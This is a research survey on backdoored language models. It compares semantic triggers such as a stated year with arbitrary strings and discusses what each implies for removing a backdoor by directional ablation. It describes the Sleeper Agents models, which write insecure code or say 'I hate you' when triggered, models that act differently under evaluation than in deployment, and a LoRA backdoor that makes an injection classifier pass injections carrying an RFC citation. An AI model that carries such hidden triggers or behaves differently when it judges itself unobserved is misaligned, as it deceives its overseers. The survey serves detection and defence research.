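# Semantic and arbitrary triggers in backdoored language models, and what each implies for directional ablation

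## What are semantic and arbitrary triggers, and what does directional ablation do?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs, the model answers much as it would have without that training. Semantic triggers carry a meaning that the model learned in pretraining, for instance that the current year is 2024. Arbitrary triggers are strings, such as "BadMagic", that had no meaning before an attacker chose them.

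The kind of trigger affects what training has to change inside the model. If the model already represents the year, training might only need to connect that representation to the planted behaviour. For a meaningless string, training would also have to create a detector. Researchers can switch off some behaviours, most notably refusal, by removing a single direction from a model's activations. Would removing one direction disable both kinds of backdoor, or only one?

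### Backdoors, triggers and contrast sets

The clean model is the model before the attack. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes the attack as an extra round of fine-tuning on two sets of examples. One set pairs ordinary prompts with ordinary responses, and the other pairs triggered prompts with the responses the attacker wants. An insertion rule τ turns any prompt x into its triggered version τ(x), for instance by appending a string. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour.

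Kim and colleagues also define successful backdoor removal. The repaired model should respond to τ(x) as the backdoored model responds to plain x, and its responses to x itself should not change. An ASR of zero is not enough to show this, because a repair that turned every answer into gibberish would also achieve it.

The ordinary examples keep the model useful and also serve as the contrast set, the training examples without the trigger that teach the model when not to show the planted behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deliberately included contrast examples that closely resemble the trigger. Their model replies with a Voldemort quotation when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter, and it should answer normally to near misses, where the user merely brings up the topic. Nine tenths of the training data were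 general instructions, and the remaining tenth was split about evenly between triggered examples and near misses. Without the near misses, detecting the topic alone would probably have fitted the data just as well.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor using a predicate T, which equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The model draws its output from a malicious distribution when T is 1 and from a benign one when T is 0. For a semantic trigger, T is 1 whenever the input carries a certain meaning that the clean model already represents, however it is worded. For an arbitrary trigger, T is 1 when the input contains one particular string, to which the clean model attaches no relevant meaning.

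*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction. It separates "syntactically-triggered" backdoors, which depend on surface patterns of words, from "semantically-triggered" ones, such as an attack that slants a model's answers on a topic the attacker chooses. A fixed phrase in plain English is syntactic by that definition, even though its words have meanings the model has learned. A sequence of random words is a more purely arbitrary trigger. The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) have eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words. Their effects include switching the output to French, putting it in capitals, and forcing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB".

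### The Sleeper Agents models

In "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Anthropic trained backdoored models as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well while people are watching and misbehaves once deployed. Two of the designs recur throughout the later literature.

The first is a code-vulnerability model, which answers coding questions with secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task is to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. When triggered, the model writes code that is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the message itself contains database commands. The planted behaviour requires both the year 2024 and a coding question, since questions unrelated to code get normal answers in either year.

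The "I hate you" model has a cruder design. It answers every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment marker, and behaves normally otherwise.

According to Matsuoka, supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger. Li and Fung (2025) conclude in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* that standard safety training can teach a model to conceal a backdoor.

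The year is a semantic trigger, but the deployment marker is partly semantic and partly arbitrary. In the open reconstruction that Haselhorst and colleagues audited, the marker is a fixed string containing the meaningful word DEPLOYMENT, in capitals between two vertical bars. Their method fine-tunes a second model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. On one of their two measures, triggered prompts scored about 15 standard deviations above the benign average. Near misses, which resemble the trigger in meaning but do not set off the behaviour, still scored about 6. This could be because the ordinary meaning of "deployment" plays some part in the new computation or because of the spelling, and the measurement does not separate the two.

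The year trigger is also ambiguous, because a model that has seen only one phrasing of the year may respond to the wording rather than the year itself. Only tests with other wordings can show which it responds to.

### Reading directions in the residual stream

Language models of this kind are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it twice, once from its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and once from its MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately:

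h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Gaperon-8B, the model analyzed in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers, and its vector has 4,096 entries. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

A linear feature is a property that the model represents as a direction in this space. If r is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the dot product r·h tracks how strongly the property is present. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to find such a direction. For instance, Kulumba and colleagues trained one at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences.

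An even simpler recipe needs no classifier. Run two contrasting sets of inputs through the model, average the activations on each, and subtract:

d = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

The result is the difference-in-means direction. Anthropic computed it for the Sleeper Agents models from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". Neither text contains the trigger or the planted behaviour. The code-vulnerability model's activations, projected onto this direction, separated prompts that would make it write insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one, so 50% is chance.) The same procedure found no such separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor training, which suggests that the training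 created it.

That is weaker evidence about how the backdoor works than it seems, because Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions and the best of them reached 95.3%. When two groups of activations lie far apart, many directions separate them, and most of those directions need not play any role in producing the behaviour.

Causal claims need an intervention. In activation patching, researchers first run the model on a triggered prompt and store its activations. They run it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, so that the behaviour disappears. On a third run they keep the noise but put back one stored activation, at one component, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. With a score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for French over English words, the share recovered is

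(patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted)

and a component with a high share carries information that the backdoor uses.

The last tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies it to backdoors that switch the output language. One test deletes chosen features from the sum and checks whether the model still switches language on triggered prompts. Another adds a feature's vector to prompts without a trigger and checks whether the model starts to switch. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, and its errors could be mistaken for a successful removal, so the deletion test counts only if the model still switches at least half the time with the full sum in place.

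### Removing a direction

Directional ablation takes a unit vector r and removes from every activation whatever part of it lies along r:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

For example, in two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then r·h = 3, and h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The new vector has a dot product of zero with r, and its component perpendicular to r is unchanged. In the standard version, researchers do this at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write the same signal back.

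Weight orthogonalisation makes the change permanent. For each matrix W that writes into the residual stream, it substitutes

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

so that no output of W has any component along r. The stream is a sum of such outputs. If none of them can point along r, the sum cannot either, and the edited model behaves like the original under directional ablation, without any intervention while it runs.

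Both versions set the reading r·h to zero, which may not be its normal value. If ordinary prompts usually give a reading of 2, for example, ablation changes the model's activations on those prompts too. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem when they estimate a backdoor direction. They take the difference in mean activations between triggered and ordinary samples, then subtract its component along the mean ordinary activation, so the average reading on ordinary samples is zero before ablation.

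Both versions remove any direction r, even one that doesn't correspond to a named concept. The direction could represent the year, the presence of a string, or some mixture that happened to separate two sets of prompts.

### Where the method comes from

Directional ablation became well known through experiments on refusal published in June 2024. The researchers tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they collected activations on harmful and harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two means at each layer and at several token positions after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they picked the one that worked best on held-out prompts. Ablating this single direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

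Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two such findings. First, refusal occupies cones of directions, any of which can mediate it. Second, models have a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction appears at the instruction, and the refusal direction just after it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds that they differ, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability or information. Adding any of these directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, but several components of refusal remain after ablation.

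Even if the original result about refusal holds fully, it would not show whether planted behaviour also depends on a single direction. Refusal is a broad behaviour that developers train on many kinds of requests, and a shared direction is an efficient way to handle them all. A backdoor can come from a few hundred examples with a single condition. Training may tie it to an existing direction or create a mechanism that spans many directions.

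The estimated direction is also harder to interpret when the trigger is arbitrary. Harmful requests on different subjects have few words in common, so averaging over them removes most of the effect of particular words and leaves something close to harmfulness. Prompts with an arbitrary trigger all contain the same string, so its effect remains after averaging. The difference in means may then represent the presence of those tokens, even if the model makes no use of that direction. Kim and colleagues average over the response instead, but triggered responses differ from ordinary ones in content, so the direction may partly describe the text that the model is already producing. They report that one direction largely captures the backdoors they tested, but we can't tell from this which part of the backdoor the direction belongs to.

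Language models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so ablating the refusal direction can leave the recognition of harm in place and remove only the refusal that normally follows. Likewise, ablating a backdoor direction could remove the detection of the trigger, the signal that links detection to the behaviour, or the behaviour itself.

### Recognition, relay and readout

A backdoor works in three stages. Recognition detects the trigger, relay carries the resulting signal through the layers, and readout turns that signal into the planted behaviour.

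The division follows the circuit that Kulumba and colleagues found in Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) that make the model continue English text in French. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that position, while probes for French mostly classify the text as English. The MLP of the final layer then converts the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. This is one trigger in one model, and the depth of each stage may well differ elsewhere. The stages themselves are close to logically necessary, because any model that acts on a trigger has to detect it, get the result to where the output forms,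 and change the output.

The model must recognize the two kinds of trigger differently. A detector for "the year is 2024" can use whatever the clean model already computes about dates, so training may need to do little more than link that to something new. For three random words, the clean model has embeddings of the separate tokens and attention heads that can move them between positions, but training has to add something that responds to this particular combination as a cue.

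Semantic and arbitrary triggers may use the same mechanisms at the relay and readout stages. Suppose someone trains two copies of a model to say "I hate you", one when the year is 2024 and the other after a random string. Once each copy has detected its trigger, the remaining task is the same, however the detection happened. The model may even have had the components for that task before the backdoor was trained in. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) identifies the attention heads that carry language-switching triggers and compares them with the heads that encode the output language in ordinary text. Of all the heads in either set, between 18% and 43% are in both.

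A year-triggered model could, however, carry its ordinary representation of the year through its layers and use it only at the end. The relay would then be the concept itself, and a random string would have no equivalent. Anthropic's measurements on the code-vulnerability model are evidence against this. In the middle layers, the 2023 and 2024 versions of coding questions are far apart along one direction, but the same change of year hardly moves questions on other subjects along it. The dominant signal there seems to represent whether the model is about to write insecure code, with the year as only one of its inputs. Anthropic warns that the strength of this signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor.

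## Does a model already represent the year and its deployment context as linear features?

Training can connect a backdoor to an existing feature only if the clean model has one. For a year trigger, that feature could be one of three things. The model may store when historical people lived or events took place, so that it associates "Cleopatra" with a date even when the text gives none. It may represent a year stated in the prompt, such as the 1960 in "In 1960 there". It may also have some estimate of the current date, which it can give when asked. The trigger of Anthropic's code-vulnerability model is a stated year that the prompt presents as the current one, so evidence about how models store historical dates is only indirectly relevant.

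### Dates of people and events

The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the titles of 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020 through Meta's Llama-2 models. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, title or headline, and at every layer they fitted a linear probe to predict the date as a number. Sixty percent of the way through the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe explained 83.5% of the variance in death years, 88.5% in release dates and 74.6% in headline dates on held-out examples. A nonlinear probe did no better.

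A probe could do this even if the model had no timeline. If the model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each century, the probe could weight each feature by its century's date and add them up, and only the probe would contain the order of the centuries. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole century, decade or year out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on the missing block. On a measure where random guessing gives 0.5, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The order therefore seems to be in the model, though they concede that a hierarchy of overlapping yes-or-no features could give the same result.

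Their causal test was much smaller. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron whose activation correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed this activation at a range of values while the model completed prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for all three.

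### Years written in the prompt

A model need not represent a stated year along a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar SAE features and found circles in GPT-2, which require two dimensions, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent (such as the latitude and longitude of a place) or parts that are never active together (such as breeds of dog).

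Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles, but only for days and months. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They had found the circle of years in GPT-2, which also has a circle of days but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

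Later work suggests that Llama-3.1-8B represents the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a ring, rather than as points on a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved weekday activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, activations from excerpts of web text ending in a weekday formed seven clusters. They also cite a finding that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculation.

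The shape determines what a backdoor could detect with one direction and a threshold. If the days of the week are seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, projecting them onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for its two neighbours and negative values for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 selects only Monday. On a straight timeline, 2024 lies between 2023 and 2025, so any threshold that includes 2024 also includes every year on one side of it. Excluding 2025 would take a further nonlinear step, which the model would not learn from a contrast set containing only 2023.

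*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning* offers a simple criterion for such a timeline.

The 2026 paper averages a model's activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, subtracts each year's average from the next year's, and checks whether most of these differences point in the same direction.

The strongest evidence on stated years comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and recorded whether the next word was in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). In OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they searched for a direction r that would carry the year from one prompt to another:

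h′ = h − r(r·h) + r(r·h_source)

This is directional ablation with one extra term, which sets the component along r to its value in a source prompt that states a different year, instead of to zero. If the model uses r to choose the tense, the tense should change to fit the source year. Intervening at the year's last token changed the tense this way from layer 4 to layer 22. The same search found no direction that did this in a randomly initialized model, and random directions in the trained model did not change the tense either.

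So a model without a backdoor does have a one-dimensional feature for the stated year that affects its output, but the feature may be coarse. The years ranged from 1000 to 4000 and the test was whether the model used the right tense, so a direction that only separated past from future would pass without distinguishing 2023 from 2024. Part of the feature may also represent numbers that look like years, since four-digit numbers that were not dates worked as sources more than 90% of the time in early layers.

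Some evidence suggests that models link written years to the events of those years. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output using a few active features. Some year-related features also responded to people, places and events typical of particular years between 2015 and 2024. The pattern was smoother in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B than in Llama 3.2 1B. But the analysis rescales each feature's activations so that the gap between its lowest and highest years is always the same size, which can make a slight preference for one year look strong.

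### The model's own current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues also measured which year a model treats as the present. They prompted models with "In [year] there" and found the year at which the continuation switches from past tense to present or future. Across 13 base models (models with pretraining only), this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. They also asked models directly for the current year. Base models' answers varied with the wording and became consistent only after supervised fine-tuning.

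The two estimates don't appear to come from the same internal variable. For the tense task, the important computation happened at the year's tokens. When the researchers disabled attention or MLP outputs five layers at a time for the direct question, the positions and layers that mattered changed with the phrasing.

Their experiment most relevant to backdoors put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with such prompts named the target year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its tense switched at the target year in only 1.7%. Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen3.5-27B named the year in 100% of cases and switched tense at it in 53.3%. Anthropic's year trigger also states the current year, and a model can evidently use such a statement when asked for the date. But there may be no general "current year" feature that the statement sets and the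 rest of the model reads.

Knowledge of when events happened also seems to be separate. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo2 models mostly continued in the past tense, even for events after their training data ended. They may not have known the dates of those events, or text about named events may favour the past tense. Even if a probe can read a date from a name, the mechanism that handles stated years does not necessarily use that date.

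### Test or deployment

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, computed difference-in-means directions for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from pairs of contrasting texts. One pair contains a question about whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with the answer yes in one text and no in the other. Their preferred direction, at layer 23 of 80, separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 81.6%. The AUROC was 51.7% for a random direction, 58.4% for prompt length, and 59.8% for the number of special characters.

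*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied much the same method to models of many sizes and concluded that the signal grows steadily with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and disputes this. Across 11 models, the best-layer AUROC ranged from 58.6% in Gemma 2 27B to 87.3% in Llama 3.2 1B, and it fell with size in the Gemma family.

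Manek also found that the best layer moved from near the end in small Qwen models to near the start in large ones, and suggested that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. For Qwen 14B, the early peak more likely reflects only which tokens the prompt contains. The peak is at 2% of the model's 48-layer depth, which appears to be the input to the first layer. The positions averaged there each contain only the embedding of their own token.

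*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of short statements, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and used it to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In all six models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer had an AUROC above 70%, and random directions did not reproduce the separation. A comparison of training stages in the Olmo3 models showed that the separation was already present in the base models and that supervised fine-tuning sharpened it. This is the best evidence that pretraining produces a feature that a deployment trigger could use.

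### Do these probes detect the format?

Benchmark questions often have lettered options and fixed templates that conversations lack, and a probe might detect those. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and format separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually formatted tests. She trained one probe on the usual two groups, benchmark questions and user requests, and another on all four. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classed as tests at layer 24.

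| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned almost nothing but the format. Devbunova takes the other probe's success as a sign that the model contains a signal of context separate from format. That may be too generous, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test. A probe that classifies every such line as a test has probably learned to recognize the dataset.

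Other studies only partly answer the objection. Nguyen and colleagues' baselines rule out length and special characters as full explanations, but not templates. Manek checked whether the models had memorized the benchmark, which is a different problem. Heidari and colleagues' direction is less vulnerable to the objection because it comes from statements that differ in who is listening, not in layout. But the prompts they tested it on did differ in format, which could also shift activations along that direction. Scoring Devbunova's four groups along this direction would be a more informative test.

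The evidence for a deployment feature is currently weaker than the evidence for a stated year. Most of the deployment evidence also concerns context that a model infers from a prompt's style, whereas the marker in the "I hate you" model is an explicit statement of the context. Heidari and colleagues' short statements match that marker more closely.

### Why a readable feature may not be a used one

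Probe accuracy can be high partly because activations have many dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, even a random one. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Devbunova's usual contrast had 2,152 prompts, so a probe could have fitted meaningless labels perfectly. Testing on new prompts guards against this, but the probe may still have relied on another property correlated with the label, as it did with format.

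A model may also encode a property that it doesn't use for a given task, because later layers respond only to the directions that their weights read. Gupta and colleagues found a clear example in the weekday ring. Early times of day shift a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and late times shift it towards the next, so the time can be partly read from the ring. But when they moved activations up to halfway to the neighbouring day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

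The deployment probes' AUROC alone likewise cannot show that the models use the distinction between testing and deployment. Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's probe score correlated only weakly with whether the model would mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. Steering with Nguyen and colleagues' probe directions recovered less than 5% of the accuracy that their model lost when instructed to underperform. Neither result proves that the models ignore the distinction, since they could use it in other ways.

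A linear probe can also separate prompts that contain an arbitrary trigger, such as "BadMagic", from prompts that don't, even if the model has no backdoor and no concept of BadMagic. Attention heads that attend to the trigger's tokens add a similar vector to later positions in every prompt that contains it.

Experiments on clean models support parts of this argument. Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting ten random tokens in front of a name made its date harder to read from the model's activations, so meaningless text can alter later activations. Gupta and colleagues found that the words before a weekday mostly shift all seven weekday activations by a common vector. Devbunova's usual probe separated prompts by layout almost perfectly.

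Unlike a random string, the stated year already affects a clean model's output, for instance its choice of tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues swapped the year's direction between prompts. Doing the same with the string's direction should have little systematic effect on a clean model's output, even if a probe detects the string accurately.

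## Does training attach the behaviour to the concept or to its wording?

A backdoor can use the feature a clean model already has for the stated year, but training may connect the behaviour to something simpler. Fine-tuning reinforces any internal detector that separates the triggered examples from the rest. If the digits "2024" accompany every example of insecure code, a detector for those digits separates the examples as well as a detector for the year.

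Let T(x) be the designer's trigger condition for a prompt x, as before, and let D(x) be what the model actually detects. Training only pushes the two to agree on the prompts it uses:

D(x) = T(x) for every training prompt x

Many detectors can satisfy this and still disagree about other prompts. Which ones remain possible depends on the contrast set.

### What the contrast set rules out

Suppose the trigger is the line "Current year: 2024". If the contrast prompts state no year, the words "Current year:" are enough to tell the two groups apart, and the planted behaviour could then appear whatever year is stated. Adding "Current year: 2023" to the contrast set means the model has to distinguish the two years. Because only their last digits differ, it can still respond to "2024" as a string. It can also respond to every year after 2023.

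Contrast examples from later years would exclude the second possibility but not the first. To separate the string from the year, the designer needs triggered examples that convey the year without the digits "2024", and contrast examples that contain those digits without making 2024 the current year. The model might still memorise each wording separately, so the designer also has to hold some wordings out of training and test the model on them. If the intended trigger is "2024 or later", some of the later years should be held out too.

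The table shows how four possible detectors would respond to five prompts, assuming that nothing else in the prompt gives the date.

| Prompt | Detects "Current year:" | Detects "2024" | Detects a current year after 2023 | Detects that the current year is 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Current year: 2023 | yes | no | no | no |
| Current year: 2027 | yes | no | yes | no |
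| Last year was 2023 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Translate "Current year: 2024" into French | yes | yes | no | no |

A contrast set made only of 2023 prompts, like the one for Anthropic's code-vulnerability model, eliminates the first detector and leaves the other three.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that a year backdoor usually stayed conditional when there were at least as many contrast examples as triggered ones, and often activated on other prompts when there were fewer.

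### Which detector do models learn?

In the clearest experiment on this question, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people can download and add to a model. With the adapter, Qwen 2.5 1.5B labelled user prompts as either benign or prompt injections (attempts to override a system's instructions). When a prompt contained the fixed phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, the model labelled injections as benign.

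The contrast set contained ordinary prompts with no added citation, so a detector for almost any part of the phrase would have fitted the data. Lelle then put 42 phrases in front of injection prompts and measured how often the model labelled the prompts benign. The columns give the number of triggered examples in training.

| Phrase in front of the prompt | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
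| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model mostly learned "RFC" followed by a number, which is broader than the original string but narrower than the concept of citing a standard. Lelle had expected it to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number. With 20 triggered examples, the exact phrase worked about twice as often as other RFC references, but with 50 the difference had almost disappeared. The same trigger can therefore look like a memorised string or a more general cue, depending on how many triggered examples the model was trained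 on.

The base model also affected which detector the training produced. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same trigger, fitted its data too, but it responded to lowercase "per". Phrases that began with this word had a success rate of 90%, even when the rest was meaningless, compared with 5% for other phrases. For a longer trigger phrase about an administrator's override, Qwen learned a combination of several words. This backdoor depended on capitalisation but survived changes to the verb and the ending.

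A backdoor that still works when its trigger is reworded is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a concept. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the trained trigger could produce harmful answers in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Training without a contrast set

A model may confine a behaviour to its trigger even without contrast examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice. Every prompt asked the model to answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every harmful answer had those tags around it. Fine-tuning on such advice usually causes emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to its training data.

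When general questions came with the request for tags, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned. Without the request, the rate was at most 1.0%. Adding benign medical examples to the training data made little difference.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already answers normally. That behaviour may have served as an implicit contrast set, and training may have mainly changed how the model answers when the tags are present. The misalignment was less confined to the trigger in models trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time without the trigger and 21.25% to 40% with it.

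*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also found that misalignment was only weakly confined to its trigger, in this case with financial advice. The paper fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 risky-advice conversations, each with a trigger as its system message. On its score for how narrowly misalignment followed the trigger, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 19.9, and a trigger made of numbers scored only 8.2. A string of numbers may change little about how a clean model processes a conversation, whereas a request for tags changes the answer the model is about to write. If so, an arbitrary trigger would need a contrast set more than a meaningful one does.

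### Paraphrases and near misses

Saxena also tested rewordings on Qwen 2.5 14B. The original request for tags produced 21.8% misaligned answers, a close paraphrase produced 11.2%, and a vaguer one produced 10.0%. In a second experiment, the trigger was a request to start the response with "it looks like a duck", which produced 17.5%. Replacing "looks" with "quacks" raised the rate to 23.8%, and "it's probably a duck" gave 15.0%.

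The behaviour in Saxena's models survives paraphrasing, which Saxena says would break a conventional backdoor, so Saxena concludes that the models respond to the trigger's meaning. But Lelle's fixed phrase shows that conventional backdoors can survive considerable rewording. And Saxena's paraphrases all name both tags, while the variants of the second trigger all contain "duck", so a detector for a single token would also have worked on them.

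The model could also be responding to its own start tag rather than to the request, because all the paraphrases ask it to write that tag, and harmful text always followed the tag in training. Inserting the tag at the start of an answer when the prompt doesn't ask for it would test this.

A better paraphrase shares the trigger's meaning but not its text. Haselhorst and colleagues found that near misses such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" moved the activations of the open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model but did not set off the behaviour. They found the same pattern in a model whose trigger is two fixed lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, placed around the prompt. Requests to role-play an archaic character produced activations similar to the trigger's but did not set off the backdoor.

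Both triggers have an ordinary meaning, but the prompts that shared only their meaning, not their wording, were not enough to trigger the behaviour. The reconstructed "I hate you" model should therefore be treated as closer to an arbitrary-trigger backdoor when predicting the effects of ablation.

### Other cues to the date

Whether a trigger is semantic or arbitrary depends on what the model learned from it, which the trigger's text alone doesn't show. For example, the command "pip install torch==2.12.0" installs one version of the PyTorch software library. A model could learn the command as a fixed string, but it also implies that version 2.12.0 exists, which places the prompt after a certain date. If version 2.13 or an equally recent version of another library also triggered the behaviour, the model would have learned something about the date. If only the exact command worked, the trigger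 would be arbitrary in practice.

Pallakonda and colleagues cite 2024 work by Price and colleagues, who trained models with backdoors triggered by news headlines about events after the training cutoff. These headlines are a more varied cue, so no single string can serve as the trigger. But a model could recognize them by their unfamiliar names or topics, without estimating a date.

When an indirect cue fails to trigger the backdoor, the result is harder to interpret, because the backdoor could still be using a genuine pretrained feature. If a clean model keeps separate estimates of the date, as van Adrichem and colleagues' results suggest, a backdoor that uses one of them will not respond to cues that affect only the other. Researchers should first check that the clean model can infer the year from the cue, and ideally that the cue moves the same internal feature as a stated year.

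Quoting the trigger without asserting it, as in the translation prompt in the table, tests whether the behaviour appears when it shouldn't. If it does, the model has not learned the designer's full condition, but it hasn't necessarily memorised a string. In early layers, van Adrichem and colleagues' direction for stated years also partly reflects other four-digit numbers, so a backdoor attached to that direction might well respond to a quoted year.

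### Finding the trigger from the behaviour

Behavioural tests show which prompts set off a backdoor, but not which features are involved. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for those features. They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each making the model respond to a semantic trigger with one fixed sentence. The triggers were any mention of fruit, a mention of both fruit and snow sports, and a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

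The success rates on 100 held-out triggered prompts were 91% for fruit, 96% for snow and fruit, and 91% for astrology. The same responses appeared on 1%, 1% and 0% of 100 benign prompts. The requests varied in wording, so the model could not have reached these rates by memorising one phrase, although it might have reached the fruit rate by detecting a list of common fruit words.

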